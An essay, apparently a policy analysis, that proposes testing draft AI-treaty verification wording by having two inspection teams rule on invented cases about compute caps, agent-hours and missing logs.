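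Dismantling nuclear warheads depends even more on rehearsal, because no treaty lets inspectors watch it. In 2009 Britain and Norway staged a mock dismantlement with their roles reversed. Norwegians played the nuclear-armed state, British officials played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons, and the mock warhead contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The inspectors relied on seals and on a detector built to give only a yes or no result. Inspectors can use such methods to track an object through dismantlement, but not to confirm that it was a real warhead at the start. Likewise, they cannot use a fingerprint of a model's weights to confirm that the first entry was honest.

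### What the Uppsala study adds

Work on AI inspection at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre has so far studied old treaties and has not included a trial. In April 2026 about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students spent two days working with the Centre's data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues sorted 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties, dated 1959 to 2015, by who carried out the inspections. In some, states inspected each other, in others a new organization inspected them, and a few treaties used inspectors from an existing organization.

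In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other in 95% of cases. An organization supplied the inspectors in 4.9% of cases under those treaties (which fits 3 of 61 mechanisms) and in 47.4% under treaties among many states (which fits 18 of 38). Organizations also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that transmit data, eight or nine times as often as states did. All ten clauses that forbade interference with the other side's satellites and similar means of monitoring, and all seven bans on concealment, came from two-state treaties.

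The figures describe what negotiators chose but don't show which choices caught more cheating. Many of the 99 mechanisms come from the same few treaties, so they are not 99 independent decisions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues nevertheless recommend a new organization with continuous monitoring of power, chip exports and cloud services, backed by visits. That suits a treaty with many members. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would more likely follow the two-state pattern, with each government sending its own inspectors. The two sides' readings of the text would then matter most, and a paper test can compare them cheaply.

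### Two teams with the same records

The test needs case writers who did not draft the treaty, two teams of inspectors, and someone to argue the laboratory's side as a real lawyer would, without helping the inspectors.

1. The case-writers invent 20 sets of records, about half of them meant as breaches. They write down what "really" happened in each and seal the answers.
2. Each government supplies a team. Both teams get identical records and the same written arguments, and may not confer.
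3. For each case, a team either reports a breach or does not. It names the paragraph and the record it relied on. Referring a case to the Commission counts as not reporting a breach.
4. The organizers compare the rulings, then the reasons, then the sealed answers.
5. The drafters reword the paragraphs that caused disagreement or wrong answers, and both teams rule on 20 new cases.

A third team, from the same government as one of the others, would help to explain any disagreement. If the two teams from one government also disagree with each other, the wording is probably the cause. If only the teams from rival governments disagree, their interests may be the cause.

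Suppose the rulings come out like this:

| | Team B reports a breach | Team B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Team A reports a breach | 8 | 3 |
| Team A does not | 1 | 8 |

The teams agree on 16 cases out of 20, or 80%. Two teams that flipped coins would also agree on some cases, so the organizers have to subtract the agreement they would expect by chance. Team A reported a breach in 11 cases (55%) and Team B in 9 (45%). If each had handed out its rulings at random at those rates, the chance of agreement in any one case would be

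*p*ₑ = (0.55 × 0.45) + (0.45 × 0.55) = 0.495

The first product is the chance that both report a breach, and the second is the chance that neither does. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from psychology, gives the share of the remaining room for agreement that the teams actually filled:

κ = (0.80 − 0.495) / (1 − 0.495) ≈ 0.60

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

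The mix of cases affects the result. Suppose the teams again agree on 16 of 20 cases, but both report a breach in only one, both report none in 15, and each reports a breach in two cases where the other doesn't. Each team then reports a breach 15% of the time, so they would agree by chance in 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5% of cases, and kappa falls to about 0.22. A government that wanted a high percentage of agreement could fill the test with obviously lawful projects.

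Twenty cases give only a rough answer. The 95% interval around 0.60 runs from about 0.26 to 0.95, and halving its width would take about 80 cases. The reasons for the disagreements are more useful to a drafter than the number. If all four disagreements concern the word "run", she knows to fix how the draft uses that word.

### Five cases

#### People approve every step and never refuse

Over 60 days, an engineer accepts all 300 experiments that a laboratory's agents propose. Registered approvers also sign every listed decision, each after the required half hour.

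Paragraphs 3(a) and 3(b) cover this work, and the laboratory satisfies both because each acceptance resets the count of unattended hours. The inspector asks when the engineer opened each set of results, what reasons she recorded, and which proposals colleagues rejected before they reached her. The laboratory says that the agents propose sensible work and that she would have rejected a bad proposal. The inspector's government replies that an engineer who accepts every proposal is not making a choice.

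The absence of refusals doesn't show whether the engineer reviewed the 300 proposals carefully. If 2% of them had deserved refusal, a careful engineer would have had a 0.2% chance of finding none to refuse. If 0.1% had, the chance would have been 74%. Nobody knows which figure applies unless the inspectors plant some bad proposals.

The draft does specify what the inspector must do. She has found none of the listed facts, so both teams should conclude that she can't report a breach and may only refer the case to the Commission under paragraph 6.

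#### A model changes a little every day

A laboratory trains a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP after the treaty takes effect. Every night it trains the model further with 3 × 10^21 FLOP, partly on data that the model generates and grades.

Paragraph 2 applies. The inspector asks for the nightly chip assignments, the fingerprints of the weights and the model's total compute. The cap is simple to apply, because the total passes 10^24 FLOP on the 167th night.

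The draft doesn't settle whether the laboratory's nightly updates break the 90-day waiting period, and two honest teams could easily disagree. The laboratory argues that its updates are one long run, which began once and needed one notice. Its opponents point out that the scheduler logs a separate job every night. They count each job as a new run, and because the model that helped to prepare it changed only the night before, they conclude that the laboratory breaks the 90-day rule every night. The Annex says that a restart from a saved copy continues the same run, which helps the laboratory, though the rule was written for crashes. The same doubt affects paragraph 3(b), because agents may need approval for a "new" model every morning or never.

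#### A safety project finds a cheaper way to train

Agents in a registered safety project are trying to make a model less sycophantic. One agent finds that reordering the training data cuts the compute needed by 30%. The laboratory wants to use the method on its next large model.

The inspector turns to paragraph 5 and asks for the project's registration, the transfer request and the capability tests. The changed model scores the same as the original, because the method reduces the compute needed for training but does not improve this model. The laboratory says that it followed every step. Another government objects that a 30% saving in compute lets a run at the cap do work that would otherwise take 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and says that a safety exemption should not allow this.

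Both teams would find no breach, so the draft gives a clear result, but the wrong one. Because the teams agree, the error would show up only when their findings are compared with the sealed answers. The approver could still refuse the transfer, or the large run that uses the method, but the draft contains no instruction to do so. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website has a relevant provision, Article IX, which would require each state to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries that fall under the treaty's research ban.

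#### Two companies in two countries share the work

A company in one country has its agents work on a training idea for 20 unattended agent-hours. It then sends the agents' notes to a partner abroad, whose agents continue for another 20. The two companies have separate owners and handle several hundred tasks this way. In one month, each uses 4 million chip-hours, or 8% of its research compute, for automated research on the joint programme. The Annex allows 6 million chip-hours.

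To check paragraph 3(a), the inspector asks for the agents' logs, the contract and the record of files sent. The first government says that only 20 hours of the work took place in its jurisdiction. Its rival cites the Annex, under which work that starts from an earlier agent's notes belongs to the same task, so the total is 40 hours. Both are reading the text correctly, because the draft counts hours by task but assigns duties by country, and it doesn't specify which country is responsible for a task that crosses a border. The inspector may also be unable to see the second half of the log.

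Paragraph 3(c) gives a clear but unhelpful answer. Each company is under both compute limits, and the rule that combines entities under common control doesn't apply to partners. Combining their percentages wouldn't put them over the limit, since two companies with shares of 8% have a joint share of 8%. Only combining their chip-hours would, because the total of 8 million exceeds the fixed limit of 6 million.

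#### A week of records is missing

A laboratory with 125,000 chips has no scheduler log for one week in June. It says that a storage system failed.

Paragraph 3(d) applies as soon as the inspector reports the gap. She asks for backups, electricity readings, signed approvals and the fingerprints of every model before and after the week. She might also want to question the staff. Scher notes that inspectors may do this under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but this draft gives her no such right. The laboratory argues that it reported the failure the same day and that nobody should lose a case because of a broken disk. The other side answers that a week is long enough for many runs. If the chips are about as fast as H100s, the cluster could perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over two hours, so it could complete about 75 runs at the cap during the gap.

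The draft settles this case. The laboratory is in breach unless other records from that week show that people directed the work, and two teams would probably agree on whether they do. This is hard on an honest laboratory, because it has lost most of the records that would clear it. The Annex could reduce this problem by requiring a sealed second copy on the premises. Greco describes a similar category in the 1991 draft of the chemical treaty, for information that inspectors could never take away from a site. With a sealed copy, innocent losses would be rare, and the presumption of breach would be easier to defend.

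### One revision

The draft needs rewording for three of the five cases. It leaves unclear whether the daily updates and the work split across a border count as automated AI research, and it misclassifies the safety project.

| Paragraph | First draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No rule for repeated updates | Add: "Successive updates to a model count as one run until they have added a tenth to its total compute, and during that run the model is not a contributing model. The next update begins a new run and makes the model a new model." |
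| 3 | No rule for shared work | Add: "Where entities share work under an agreement, the agent-hours and compute that all of them spend on it count in full against each, in whatever country they operate. Each Party shall give inspectors the records of such work." |
| 5 | "If the changed model beats the original on a capability test by more than the margin in the Annex, the transfer also needs the treaty body's consent." | "If the changed model beats the original on a capability test by more than the margin in the Annex, or if the project's method cuts the compute needed to train the Annex's reference model by more than a stated amount, the transfer also needs the treaty body's consent." |

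With these changes, the laboratory that updates its model every night can do so for 17 nights. The eighteenth update would begin a new run, and the laboratory would have to wait 90 days because the model helped to prepare that run and has just changed. For small repairs that use 10^20 FLOP a night, the allowance would last 500 nights. But a laboratory could not make an urgent safety fix during the 90 days, so the drafters would have to decide whether to add another exception.

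Each of the two partner companies would now have 40 agent-hours on a task and 8 million chip-hours in the month, so inspectors in either country could report both figures. Governments are most likely to resist the new duty to hand over records, because it opens a company's files to inspectors over work done partly abroad.

The revised safety rule would stop the more efficient training method at the project's boundary if the stated amount were below 30%. The result also depends on the reference model, because some methods save far more compute on large models than on small ones. A small reference model could therefore let an important discovery through, while a large one would make every test require a lot of compute.

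The teams should rule on 20 new cases next, because the drafters have just written the answers to the previous five into the text. In one of the new cases, a company should publish its agents' notes on a public website, where its former partner reads them. The two have no agreement, so the new rule on shared work wouldn't apply. Deleting "under an agreement" would close that gap, but it would also make every laboratory responsible for the hours spent on any published research it used.
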